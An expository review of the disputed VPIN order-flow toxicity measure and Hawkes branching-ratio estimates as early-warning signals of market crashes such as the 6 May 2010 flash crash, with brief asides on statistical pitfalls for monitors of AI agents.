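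VPIN's developers also tried a trade-by-trade version for 6 May. It rose before the crash, though less sharply, then dropped to unusually low levels while the market recovered by more than 4 per cent. They thought it highly unlikely that trading had been balanced during such a strong rebound, so they blamed misclassified trades and set this version aside. They may be right, but VPIN's behaviour on the day of the crash influenced their choice of method, so that day is a weaker test of the method they chose.

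### The claims about 6 May 2010

VPIN's level depends on the bucket size and classification method, so its inventors rank each reading against all readings for the same contract. E-mini readings averaged 0.23 between January 2008 and June 2011, and the top 10 per cent were above about 0.31. On 6 May 2010, VPIN came close to 0.5.

According to López de Prado, VPIN had entered the top 10 per cent of readings by 11:56 a.m. Eastern Time and the top 5 per cent by 1:08 p.m. The large sale began at 2:32 p.m., so these warnings would have preceded it by 2 hours 36 minutes and 1 hour 24 minutes. The strongest claim appeared in the inventors' first paper on the crash, *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2011). As Andersen and Bondarenko quote it, VPIN had reached "its highest level in the history of the E-mini S&P 500" by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the sale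 began. That paper used the tick rule, whereas López de Prado's times come from bulk classification.

VPIN was already high before the large order reached the market, so the order cannot have caused that high reading. This fits both the inventors' argument that the market was fragile before the sale and the regulators' account of that afternoon.

López de Prado contrasts VPIN with the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders expect over the next month, calculated from option prices. The VIX opened at 25.92 on the day of the crash and peaked at 40.69 at 3:28 p.m., well after share prices had hit bottom. That peak was less than half the 89.53 it had reached in October 2008. He concludes that the VIX reacted to the crash rather than predicting it.

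Of the three claims, the one about the top 10 per cent holds up best. VPIN reached the top 10 per cent of its readings at least two hours before the crash, whether its inventors used one-minute bars, ten-second bars or individual trades. They ranked the readings against a sample that ran until 2011, which nobody could have done at the time, but this probably made little difference because the threshold for the top 10 per cent was 0.305 in the data before the crash and 0.318 in the data after it. However, such readings are common. By definition they make up a tenth of all readings, an average of about five a day, although they tend to cluster on turbulent days.

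An all-time record would be much more remarkable, but it is also easier to get wrong. VPIN's inventors treat readings of 0.45 and 0.50 as practically equivalent because both are in the top 1 per cent, so a small change in the data or the method could change which day holds the record. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN reached its record only after the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied, in a comment also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that their critics had attacked a method they do not advocate.

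### Other market falls

Easley and colleagues describe two further cases that seem to support their claims. On 14 March 2011, during the Fukushima nuclear crisis, VPIN for the E-mini was in the top 3 per cent by 3 p.m., and the contract lost about 2.5 per cent between 6 p.m. and 11 p.m. Trading was light that evening, so VPIN can be high without heavy trading. On 5 May 2011, VPIN for crude oil futures entered the top 10 per cent by 9:53 a.m. and stayed there while the price fell by more than 8 per cent.

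VPIN's inventors also report a miss on 8 June 2011, when natural gas futures fell 8.1 per cent and recovered within seconds while VPIN was fairly low. The Financial Times reported speculation about a typing error or a faulty algorithm. The inventors argue that VPIN should not predict such accidents, because no toxic flow precedes them. This is consistent with their theory, but any miss could be explained the same way unless someone can establish the cause of a crash without looking at VPIN.

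### Evidence on volatility

Judging how often VPIN gives false alarms takes more than a few dramatic days of data. The best evidence in the 2012 paper compares VPIN with the size of the price change over the next bucket, using about 44,500 E-mini readings. For this comparison, the inventors averaged over 250 buckets, about a week of trading, instead of 50. The correlation between the logarithm of VPIN and the size of the next price change was 0.40.

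They also sorted the readings into twenty equal groups, from lowest to highest. Price changes of more than 0.75 per cent never followed a reading in the lowest tenth, but they followed about 15 per cent of readings in the highest twentieth. More than 84 per cent of all changes that large came directly after a reading in the top quarter.

Going by these figures, an alarm that went off whenever VPIN was in the top quarter would have caught 84 per cent of the large price changes, with a false positive rate of about 24 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of the alarms would have been followed by a large change in the next bucket, because large changes were rare. The AUC is roughly 0.87.

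That is a strong result, but none of these figures compares VPIN with realised volatility, which also helps predict future volatility because volatile periods tend to last.

VPIN's inventors respond to its many false alarms by arguing that the danger comes from persistent toxicity, so one bucket is too short a test. They therefore measured the largest price change between any two buckets during each period when VPIN stayed within the same twentieth of its range. With the most favourable settings, this change exceeded 0.75 per cent in 79 per cent of the periods VPIN spent in one of the top five twentieths.

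This figure is less impressive because such changes were also common at lower levels of VPIN. With the same settings, 33 per cent of visits to the lowest twentieth included one, as did 44 per cent of visits to a twentieth in the middle of the range. The changes were still more frequent when VPIN was high, but some may have begun as soon as it rose, so the test provides little evidence about lead time.

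Other researchers have found some support for VPIN. *Flow toxicity of high-frequency trading and its impact on price volatility*, a study of Korean stock index futures, reports that VPIN predicts short-term volatility well and recommends bulk classification. The inventors thank a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for confirming their calculations for the flash crash.

### A futures contract and a new kind of circuit breaker

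*The Exchange of Flow Toxicity* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) proposed a futures contract whose value would depend on VPIN. Market makers could buy it as insurance, since it would pay out when toxicity was higher than expected and offset some of their trading losses. Its price would also show how much toxicity traders expected. VPIN's inventors hoped the insurance would encourage market makers to keep trading under stress, which might have prevented the flash crash.

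They also proposed that exchanges and regulators use VPIN to slow or halt trading. Ordinary circuit breakers react to price moves, so they act only once a fall has begun. López de Prado told Bloomberg in October 2010 that this "stops the infection after the infection is already widespread", and that VPIN could have given two hours' warning on 6 May. He also told the Wall Street Journal that breakers based on VPIN could complement those based on prices. *Assessing VPIN Measurement of Order Flow Toxicity Using Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) reproduces his remarks to both newspapers. According to a later event notice from Imperial College London, regulators were considering VPIN as a trigger.

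The patent application *Systems and Methods for Controlling Electronic Exchange Behavior* (Lopez de Prado, O'Hara and Easley, 2012) describes a gentler option, in which the exchange would favour either buy or sell orders when matching trades, depending on the level of VPIN or on how long it had been above a threshold. If sellers were overwhelming the market, for example, the exchange could slow sales while buyers caught up. The exchange could not tell from ordinary VPIN which side to slow, so the application also covers measures specific to buying or selling. The inventors disclose in the 2012 paper that they had a financial interest in the patent.

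False alarms would be a serious problem if VPIN were used to trigger trading halts. In the E-mini data, about 85 per cent of readings in the top twentieth were followed by a price change of 0.75 per cent or less in the next bucket. A public warning could also start the withdrawal it was supposed to prevent, if many market makers treated a high reading as a reason to leave.

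## Recomputing VPIN: what Andersen and Bondarenko found and how its authors replied

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko, two finance professors who had long worked on forecasting volatility, began to study VPIN in late 2010. Its inventors reported that it forecast short-term volatility much better than the VIX in turbulent times, although it used none of the usual volatility indicators. If so, other researchers had overlooked something in the trading records.

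Andersen and Bondarenko obtained the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from January 2008 to July 2010 and followed the VPIN inventors' method. Much of their result for 6 May 2010 matched the inventors'. VPIN, computed with the tick rule, rose from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 at 2:30 p.m., just before the large sale began. It reached its highest value in their sample later that day, but only after the crash was over.

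### How unusual the reading was

Tick-rule VPIN had exceeded 0.53 on 26 days before 6 May 2010, or 4.3 per cent of the earlier trading days, about one a month. The bulk-volume version had exceeded its own 2:30 p.m. reading on 49 earlier days, or 8.1 per cent. Both readings were high, but VPIN had been higher many times since 2008.

VPIN depends on where each bucket begins, which depends on the first trade in the sample, perhaps years earlier. One extra trade on the first day shifts every later bucket. To see how much this matters, Andersen and Bondarenko computed 400 versions of tick-rule VPIN for 6 May, each starting 100 contracts later than the one before, to cover a whole bucket of 40,000. At 2:30 p.m. the versions ranged from 0.52 to 0.56 and none had reached a record, which suggests that a small difference in the data doesn't explain why the two teams disagreed about the record.

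The versions then diverged further. Their peaks ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, and at least one fell during the crash while others rose. If an alarm had a fixed threshold, two regulators using the same formula and almost the same data could therefore disagree about whether it had gone off.

The differences are this large because VPIN ignores the direction of each imbalance, so chance imbalances towards buying and towards selling cannot cancel. When Andersen and Bondarenko kept the direction and averaged over the same 50 buckets, the two versions that had differed most at 3 p.m. almost coincided. In this signed average, selling built up from about 1 p.m. and increased sharply just after 2 p.m., half an hour before the large sale began.

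That looks more like a leading indicator than VPIN does. But Andersen and Bondarenko noticed it after the fact, in data from a single day, and it may mostly reflect the fall in prices. In a longer sample, their 2013 paper *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* found a correlation of 0.53 between signed imbalances and price changes over the same buckets.

### How heavy trading raises VPIN

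The tick rule treats all the trades in a minute as being on the same side. When a bucket takes many minutes to fill, buying minutes and selling minutes partly cancel. When trading speeds up, each bucket covers fewer minutes, so they cancel less. If one minute of trading fills the whole bucket, the rule labels all 40,000 contracts as buys or all of them as sells, and the measured imbalance is 1 regardless of the true mix of buying and selling.

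Andersen and Bondarenko illustrate this with a bucket of 1,000 contracts. At normal speed it takes six minutes to fill, and the rule counts 500 buys and 500 sells. They then run the same trades, in the same order and at the same prices, at higher speeds:

| Trading speed | One-minute blocks in the bucket | Measured imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 0 |
| 2 times normal | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 times normal | 2 | 0 |
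| 4 times normal | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 times normal | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 times normal or more | 1 | 1 |

The measured imbalance jumps around, but it tends to rise with speed. To calculate the average effect, suppose that every minute has the same volume and that a coin toss decides whether the rule labels it as buying or selling. For an even number of minutes Q = 2q, the expected imbalance is

F(Q) = (2q)! / (2^(2q) · q! · q!)

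and an odd number, 2q + 1, gives the same value. For large Q this is close to √(2/(πQ)). The expected imbalance is 0.27 with eight minutes in the bucket, 0.5 with two and 1 with one.

During regular trading hours, an average bucket takes eight or nine minutes to fill. Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, each bucket filled in less than a minute. VPIN would therefore have climbed steeply during the crash even if buying and selling had been balanced.

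With a fixed bucket size, slow growth in trading raises VPIN over time, just as a sudden burst does. Average daily volume in the E-mini rose from about 970,000 contracts in 2006 to more than 2 million in 2010. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, a bucket of 36,500 contracts took 22 minutes to fill in the quietest month of their longer sample and 4.5 minutes in the busiest.

A monitor of AI agents could easily have the same problem. A company might label each minute by whether its agents mostly approved or mostly refused requests, and then measure one-sidedness over batches of 1,000 decisions. As business grew, the measure would approach 1, and the company might conclude that its agents had begun to copy one another.

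### Forecasts with and without buy and sell information

VPIN could still be useful despite its mechanical link with volume, because heavy trading may itself be a sign of danger. To test whether the buy and sell labels add anything, Andersen and Bondarenko built a control that discards them. For each bucket, they counted the minutes it contained and replaced the measured imbalance with the coin-toss value F(Q), then averaged over 50 buckets as usual. If VPIN detects toxic order flow, it should forecast volatility better than this control.

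They compared several predictors by R², the share of the variation in later volatility that each one explains by itself. They measured volatility as the average size of price changes over either the next bucket or the next 50 buckets, about a day of trading.

| Predictor | R², next bucket | R², next 50 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-rule VPIN | 2% | 8% |
| Control without buy and sell labels | 8% | 27% |
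| Trading volume over the past day | 9% | 34% |
| Bulk-volume VPIN | 11% | 39% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

Tick-rule VPIN did much worse than the control, so the labels hurt the forecast. Trading volume, which is public, did better than either. Adding tick-rule VPIN to volume raised the 50-bucket R² only from 34 to 35 per cent, and the sign was wrong, since at a given volume a higher VPIN was followed by slightly lower volatility.

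As another check, Andersen and Bondarenko applied the tick rule to blocks of 1,000 contracts instead of minutes, which removes the link with trading speed. This version of VPIN was not unusual on 6 May, and over the whole sample it tended to be low when the VIX was high, with a correlation of −0.40.

Bulk-volume VPIN forecasts better because bulk classification counts any minute with a large price move as one-sided. If volatility doubles, the share of minutes in which the method assigns at least 95 per cent of volume to one side rises from 10 to 41 per cent, even when the true balance of orders stays the same. Bulk-volume VPIN is therefore partly a measure of realised volatility.

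The VIX's 78 per cent is not evidence that it can predict crashes. The sample covers the financial crisis of 2008 and the calmer period after it, and an indicator that follows such slow swings will explain most of the variation. VPIN's inventors care about danger that builds up within hours. Andersen and Bondarenko accept that VPIN might not be very informative in calm markets but still be informative in rare toxic ones, so they plotted the readings available just before the crash. Tick-rule VPIN was somewhat high but within its usual range, and none of the other predictors, including the VIX, gave a clear warning.

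### The inventors' rejoinder

Easley and colleagues' rejoinder appeared in print in 2014. They maintained that VPIN works and that both independent research and their critics' own results confirm this. The critics, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), quote and dispute the rejoinder's main points in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*.

VPIN's inventors complained that Andersen and Bondarenko had tested the tick rule after the inventors had moved on to bulk classification. That was a fair objection to the early drafts, but the published article examines both methods. Andersen and Bondarenko say they delayed it to add bulk classification.

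The claim that the critics' own results support VPIN refers to the table of forecasts, in which bulk-volume VPIN beats the control. Andersen and Bondarenko reply that beating a control with no information about buying and selling is a minimum requirement, and that the VIX does about twice as well. In their longer sample, bulk-volume VPIN added no information about future volatility beyond what current realised volatility already provided.

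The two sides disagree most about whether such comparisons matter. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, VPIN's inventors consider benchmarks irrelevant to what they set out to show. That position has some merit if VPIN is meant to tell market makers how much they are losing to informed traders, since they might want to know that even when volatility is easy to forecast by other means. But the inventors' main statistical evidence was that VPIN forecasts volatility. Bid-ask spreads, the number of quotes and the number of trades also forecast volatility, because they move with its current level. A successful forecast therefore cannot show that VPIN measures toxicity.

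On the flash crash itself, the inventors shifted their ground slightly. They now argued that isolated higher readings in the past were beside the point, because VPIN had stayed above its 99 per cent level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko's figures contradict this. They give the share of all readings that were lower:

| Time on 6 May | Tick-rule VPIN | Bulk-volume VPIN |
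|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 2:30 p.m. | 98.5% | 94.7% |

Neither version had reached 99 per cent when the sale began. It was also not rare for VPIN to stay as high as it was at 1:30 p.m. Tick-rule VPIN had spent at least an hour above its 1:30 p.m. level on 39 earlier days, and bulk-volume VPIN on 131, more than a fifth of all the days before the crash.

López de Prado's timeline, in which VPIN entered the top 5 per cent by 1:08 p.m., fits the tick-rule column but not the bulk-volume one. The inventors had already given the same time in their 2011 paper, which used the tick rule. By Andersen and Bondarenko's calculation, the bulk-volume method, which the inventors now prefer, would have given a weaker and later warning.

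López de Prado had also contrasted VPIN with the VIX, which peaked long after share prices hit bottom. Andersen and Bondarenko attribute the late peak to options trading so patchy that it distorted the index. When the VIX is calculated from a consistent set of options, it peaks just as share prices hit bottom. It is therefore a coincident indicator and still gives no advance warning.

But the VIX had also risen earlier in the day. In their answer to the rejoinder, Andersen and Bondarenko divided the VIX by its average over the previous 21 trading days. By 2 p.m. this ratio was higher than almost 99 per cent of its readings, while bulk-volume VPIN was higher than about 80 per cent of its own. They did not search for the best averaging period, but the comparison still uses one indicator on one day. They offer it only to show that VPIN was not uniquely alarming.

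### How rare is a 99 per cent reading?

VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so an alarm set at a level that only 1 per cent of readings exceed would go off every other day if those high readings were evenly spread.

In practice, high readings come in clusters. Andersen and Bondarenko took the highest bulk-volume reading of each day and counted the days on which it crossed a given threshold:

| Threshold, as a share of all readings | Days on which VPIN crossed it |
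|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2% |
| 95% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 3.1% |

The 99 per cent alarm would thus have gone off on about eight days a year, with about 16 readings above the threshold on each day. By the same calculation, it would not yet have gone off by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May. The inventors had once given the 90 per cent level as an example of a trigger for a temporary trading halt, which would have stopped the market on roughly one day in six.

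An operator needs to know how many days or shifts will include an alarm, and can't work that out from the percentage of readings that trigger one. The problem gets worse as readings become more frequent. A monitor that computes a statistic every second produces 86,400 readings a day, and on average 864 of them will exceed the 99 per cent level.

### Telling buyers from sellers

VPIN's inventors had set aside the version computed from individual trades because they believed it misclassified too many trades. Andersen and Bondarenko tested that belief with the exchange's quote and trade records from February 2006 to March 2011.

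These records list every change in the best bid and offer in sequence. In one case, the best offer is 99 contracts at 1289.75, then five contracts trade at that price and the offer shrinks to 94. The buyer must have accepted the seller's offer, so the trade is a buy. The researchers could identify the active side this way in more than 99.95 per cent of trades.

Measured against these labels, the tick rule applied to each trade misclassified 2.3 per cent of volume at the level of whole buckets, while bulk classification by the minute misclassified 8.3 per cent. Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from hundreds of shares traded on Nasdaq. Andersen and Bondarenko report that, in that study, the trade-by-trade tick rule misclassified 9.2 per cent of trades and the best form of bulk classification 20.3 per cent. VPIN based on the tick rule correctly identified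 91 to 93 per cent of toxic episodes, compared with 64 to 70 per cent for the bulk version. The results were similar for 2005 and 2011, which is evidence against the idea that high-speed trading had made the tick rule obsolete.

The errors of bulk classification grow with volatility, so it exaggerates imbalances when markets are turbulent. An error of 8.3 per cent might not matter if it were random. Even on ordinary days, its estimates of the imbalance are large when the market opens and closes, when trading is busiest, and small around noon, although the true imbalance is about the same all day.

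When Andersen and Bondarenko computed VPIN from the correct labels, it was negatively correlated with future volatility, the opposite of what the theory of toxic flow predicts. For versions based on the tick rule, they had offered the partial explanation that prices switch direction more often in volatile markets, so successive blocks of trades receive the same label less often and the imbalances average out. In their final article on the subject, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (2015), they concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because rising volatility produces systematic errors in bulk classification.

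The inventors' best reply is that an informed trader doesn't have to be the active side of a trade. Someone who knows prices will fall can post an offer to sell and wait. The large seller on 6 May may well have done this, since only about half of its orders were market orders. With correct labels, the rest of its sales would count as buys whenever a buyer accepted its offer.

Andersen and Bondarenko answer that no other standard exists and that VPIN's inventors used the same one in their own accuracy tests. This shows that the inventors were inconsistent, but not that active buying and selling reveal which traders are informed. The evidence is strong that bulk classification measures active trading badly, but it is still an open question whether even a perfect measure of active trading would capture toxicity.

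### The Lawrence Berkeley search

VPIN's inventors emphasised independent research, mostly by computer scientists and mathematicians at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility*, Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013) tested VPIN on 94 futures contracts, from share indices to coffee and natural gas, using about 3 billion trades from between January 2007 and July 2012.

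They divided trades into small blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, so a burst of trading could not inflate VPIN by filling a whole bucket within one minute. But they used bulk classification, so VPIN still depended on recent price changes.

Anyone who computes VPIN has to make many choices. Wu and colleagues varied six of them:

- how to set a single price for each block (5 options)
- the number of buckets per day (5)
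- the length of the moving average (4)
- how long to watch the market after a warning (4)
- the formula that turns price changes into buy shares (5)
- the threshold for a warning (8)

Multiplied together, these give 16,000 designs, and the team ran every one on all 94 contracts.

After each warning, they measured the largest gain or loss between any two trades in the period that followed. They counted the warning as false if that gain or loss was no larger than the average for 10,000 randomly chosen periods. Their "false positive rate" is therefore the share of warnings that were false, which could be very different from the rate as usually defined.

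The best design had a false positive rate of about 7 per cent, averaged over all the contracts. The median design had a rate of about 20 per cent, and 70 designs were wrong more than half the time. Warnings issued at random would probably also be wrong more than half the time, because a few extreme periods raise the average above the level of most periods. VPIN therefore contains information about coming volatility.

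The researchers chose the best design on the same data they used to score it, which tends to make the chosen design look better than it is. But the ten best designs all scored between 7.1 and 7.5 per cent with broadly similar settings, so the result doesn't depend on one combination of settings that happened to do well. A follow-up by Song, Wu and Simon confirms that the settings strongly affect the false positive rate.

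In the study, one processor core needed about 1.5 seconds to compute VPIN for one contract over five and a half years and score its warnings. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to prevent anyone from monitoring a large population of agents in real time.

The meaning of the 7 per cent depends on how hard the task was. Wu and colleagues list 28 days with warnings for the E-mini at the 99 per cent threshold. They include 6 May 2010, but 20 of them fall in October and November 2008. At the height of the financial crisis, most traders could have predicted without VPIN that the next few hours might be more volatile than average.

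Andersen and Bondarenko made this point with a benchmark test. They replaced VPIN with the S&P 500's realised volatility that day and used it to predict above-average volatility the next day. They used a standard formula without any tuning.

| Realised volatility above this percentile | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|
| 70th | 10.8% |
| 80th | 3.0% |
| 90th | 1.2% |
| 95th | 0% |
| 99th | 0% |

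On this criterion, a rule that predicts a volatile day whenever the previous day was volatile makes no mistakes at the 95th percentile. The two tests are not strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues averaged over 94 very different contracts, and their best designs covered only the next tenth of an average day's trading. Andersen and Bondarenko used one index and a full day, and they acknowledge that Wu and colleagues' task may have been harder.

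Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014), in *Testing VPIN on Big Data*, raised a different objection, that the zeros in the table come from cases with no warnings at all, where the false positive rate would be zero divided by zero. This can hardly be right, because Andersen and Bondarenko set their thresholds as percentiles of the volatility data, so about 5 per cent of days must lie above the 95th percentile. A sample of 667 days, the size of their original one, would therefore give about 33 warnings.

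Wu and colleagues also denied that a 99 per cent threshold produces too many alarms. They counted an average of fewer than 20 per contract in five and a half years, but they treat a run of high readings as a single event, whereas their critics count days. Measured in days, the two results are closer than the argument suggests. E-mini warnings occurred on 28 days, about 2 per cent of the trading days in the Berkeley data, compared with the critics' 3.1 per cent.

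The study's independence was also disputed because López de Prado had become an affiliate of the laboratory. The Berkeley team replied that a CFTC official had suggested the work more than a year before he became an affiliate, and that López de Prado had not been directly involved in their publications. But their 2013 paper thanks him for help without which they could not have started or finished it. The lack of a benchmark is a more serious weakness, since it would limit the study's conclusions even if he had had no connection to the team.

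A rule based on today's volatility would have been right almost every day in the autumn of 2008, but it could not have warned of the first violent day after a calm period. The perfect score in the benchmark test shows that "above-average volatility" is too easy a target for a warning system, but not that realised volatility can predict crashes.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still treat the question as contested. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, October 2026), a study of cryptocurrency trading, summarises Andersen and Bondarenko's criticism and notes that VPIN's inventors dispute it. The study does not test VPIN. It uses a randomised baseline for its own measure of one-sided trading, much as Andersen and Bondarenko did with their coin-toss control. It treats the result as an upper limit on informed trading because large traders split their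 orders, which makes even uninformed trading look one-sided over short periods.

Some parts of the dispute are more settled than others. The claim that VPIN reached a record high before the flash crash failed in all 400 of Andersen and Bondarenko's tick-rule versions, and VPIN's inventors no longer relied on that claim in their later defence. Both sides accept that VPIN can forecast volatility to some degree.

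It is less certain whether VPIN adds anything to volume and realised volatility. The evidence that it doesn't is detailed and persuasive, but most of it comes from two researchers and one futures contract. Chakrabarty and colleagues independently support only the findings on classification accuracy. As for the evidence in VPIN's favour, Andersen and Bondarenko point out that none of the studies cited in the rejoinder compares VPIN's forecasts with those of a benchmark.

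The Berkeley data would allow a much better test. Researchers could fix one VPIN design in advance and forecast volatility in all 94 contracts after July 2012, first from volume and realised volatility alone and then with VPIN added. If adding VPIN consistently improved the forecasts, the case against it would be much weaker. But success at forecasting volatility would be only indirect evidence about flash crashes, and a direct test would need many more than one crash.

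## The branching ratio of trading activity: a second disputed predictor

VPIN measures how one-sided trading is. Another proposed warning sign is the branching ratio n, which measures how much trading activity triggers further activity. It is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated n from the timing of price changes and suggested that a rise towards 1 could warn of a flash crash.

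### The Hawkes process

Their estimates rely on the Hawkes process, a model in which each event briefly raises the chance of more events. Seismologists use it to describe aftershocks. The expected number of events per second at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβ exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μ covers events with outside causes, such as reactions to news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each one initially raises the rate by nβ, and the effect then fades with a memory time of 1/β. Over all later times, each event directly triggers n further events on average.

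Suppose μ is 0.3 events per second, n is 0.7 and the memory time is ten seconds. A price change then raises the rate by 0.07 events per second at first and by about 0.026 ten seconds later. The average rate is μ/(1 − n), or one event per second. Outside causes account for 0.3 of that and earlier events for the other 0.7. As long as conditions stay the same, n is therefore also the share of activity that the market itself generates.

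An analyst estimates μ, n and β from the timing of price changes, because the data don't show which change caused which. Triggered events tend to follow closely on others, while outside events arrive independently, so the analyst looks for the values that make the observed times most probable. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) shows the effect of n in simulated streams that all average two events per second. At n = 0.3 the events are spread almost evenly, while at n = 0.9 they come in bursts that reach 20 to 30 per second, separated by long gaps.

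### Two falls in the spring of 2010

Filimonov and Sornette applied the model to about 24 million price changes in the E-mini between January 1998 and August 2010. They measured the price as the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, because the price of the last trade jumps back and forth between the two even when neither has changed.

They estimated n in short windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes because the model assumes a constant background rate, which is reasonable for ten minutes but not for a whole day. A standard test of fit rejected the model in only 0.12 per cent of the 10-minute windows but in more than half of the hour-long windows. But a short window misses any influence that lasts longer than the window.

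The average estimate of the branching ratio, n, rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. Filimonov and Sornette attributed the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading. To check that n didn't simply measure how busy the market was, they scattered each day's price changes at random over the day and estimated n again. The new estimates were too low to explain the rise.

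They then compared the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with the fall in American shares on 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt. The two falls were similar in size and volume, and the pace of price changes rose similarly on both days until 2:30 p.m. On 27 April n stayed within its normal range, but by 2:30 on 6 May it had risen above the 95th percentile of the previous day's readings. It peaked at 0.95 at 2:45, up from an earlier average of 0.72.

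On these figures, the warning from n came two minutes before the large sale began and about 15 minutes before the trading pause. n also distinguished a self-reinforcing fall from one caused by news, which volume and the pace of trading could not do.

However, the comparison covers only two days, both chosen because prices had fallen. It doesn't show how often n left its normal range on days without a crash. With a new estimate every five minutes, there are about 80 readings a day, so about four would exceed the 95th percentile even on a day exactly like the one before. The lead time is also uncertain. If "2:30" marks the middle of a ten-minute window, the reading includes price changes up to 2:35, after the sale had started.

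### A market that always looks critical

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) challenged the long-run rise. They fitted a Hawkes process to the same futures contract from 1998 to 2011, but in two-month windows and with a different assumption about how each event's influence fades. They assumed a power law, which falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so an event can still have some effect weeks later. With this assumption, n stayed close to 1 throughout the period.

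They also had a theoretical reason to expect this. In a Hawkes process with n below 1, the variance of the number of events in a long period is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. That factor is 1 when events are independent, 4 when n is 0.5 and 100 when n is 0.9. In real markets, busy and quiet spells last so long that the factor keeps growing as the period gets longer. A Hawkes process whose conditions never change can produce this growth only if n equals 1.

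If they are right, n measured this way is useless as an alarm, since it would have been at the danger level every day since 1998. But a two-month average can't show whether triggering within a few minutes increased on a single afternoon. Hardiman and his colleagues accept that short-term triggering increased over the years, and they explicitly reserve judgement on whether n gave early warning of the flash crash.

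### How the assumed memory changes the estimate

Under a power law, the share of an event's influence that comes after time T is (τ₀/T)^ε, where τ₀ is roughly the shortest reaction time in the market. A small ε means the influence fades slowly. Hardiman and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.15. If τ₀ is one second, the share that comes after 30 minutes is (1/1800)^0.15, or 0.32.

Suppose an analyst finds that each price change triggers 0.68 others within 30 minutes. If influence fades exponentially with a memory time of ten seconds, all the triggering is over by then and n is 0.68. If it fades as the power law above, each price change will trigger another 0.32 later and n is 1. The same observation is therefore consistent with both a fairly stable market and one at the threshold of instability.

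The formula also offers an explanation for the long-run rise. Suppose n is always 1 and only the reaction time changes. The number of events triggered within the window is then:

| Shortest reaction time τ₀ | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Within two months of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

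As traders react faster, more of the triggering happens within a short time, so estimates of n from a model with a short memory rise. Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They held n at 1 throughout, shortened the reaction time from year to year as in the real market, and fitted the exponential model to 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like Filimonov and Sornette's.

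But the power law extrapolates far beyond the data. With a reaction time of one second, the simple formula places 5 per cent of an event's influence more than about 80 years of trading later. Hardiman and colleagues fitted a truncated version to two months of data at a time, but even in that version, 95 per cent of the influence takes almost two years to take effect.

### False signs of criticality

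The reply came the same year. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, simulated data with a known branching ratio, added common features of real market records and estimated n from the result:

| Feature of the simulated data | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the gaps between events are extremely long | 0.7 | 0.98 |
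| n changes halfway through | 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The background rate changes by 40% halfway through | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Independent events arrive in one-second batches, but the analyst trusts the milliseconds | 0 | 0.86 |
| Independent events, with a different rate each day | 0 | About 1 |

The last row is the most damaging to the claim that markets are always critical. For each day from 1998 to 2012, Filimonov and Sornette kept the actual number of E-mini price changes but placed them at random times within the day, so that no event triggered any other. The fitted n was still close to 1 for almost the whole period. It stayed above 0.8 even when they left out days with shortened trading, and the usual test of fit didn't detect the problem.

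The variance formula shows how this can happen. Suppose price changes never trigger one another, but half of all days have about 10,000 of them and the other half about 20,000, because some days bring more news. The variance of the daily count is then about 1,700 times its mean. If all of that variance is attributed to triggering, solving 1/(1 − n)² = 1,700 gives an n of 0.98. A changing flow of news can therefore produce the same extra variance that *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the field, describes as the intuitive sign of self-excitation.

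Filimonov and Sornette also accused their critics of stopping at the wrong solution. They found their best fit for March and April 2001 at n = 0.08, while a search from a poor starting point got stuck at 1.11, close to the critics' estimate.

This objection is weaker than it looks. The best fit, which gives 0.08, implies that traders reacted within about 0.3 milliseconds, but Filimonov and Sornette show that timestamps from those years could be wrong by a second or more. The estimate may therefore describe how the data feed grouped its messages rather than how people traded. For the years after 2006, Filimonov and Sornette's own best power-law fits gave branching ratios of about 0.8 to 1.1, not far from what Hardiman and colleagues found.

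The reply also raises doubts about the flash-crash result. Its simulations show that changing conditions inflate n, and Filimonov and Sornette say this also happens with an exponential memory. Conditions changed very quickly on the afternoon of 6 May, so part of the rise in n could be the same kind of error. The 27 April data are some evidence against this, though only from a single day, because trading sped up in a similar way until 2:30 p.m. and n stayed within its range.

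### Tests up to 2026

Later work casts doubt on the claim that markets are always critical. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the background rate vary and used a statistical criterion to decide how much variation the data justified. They strongly rejected criticality in the markets they studied. Sornette also co-wrote the original paper, so this result isn't independent.

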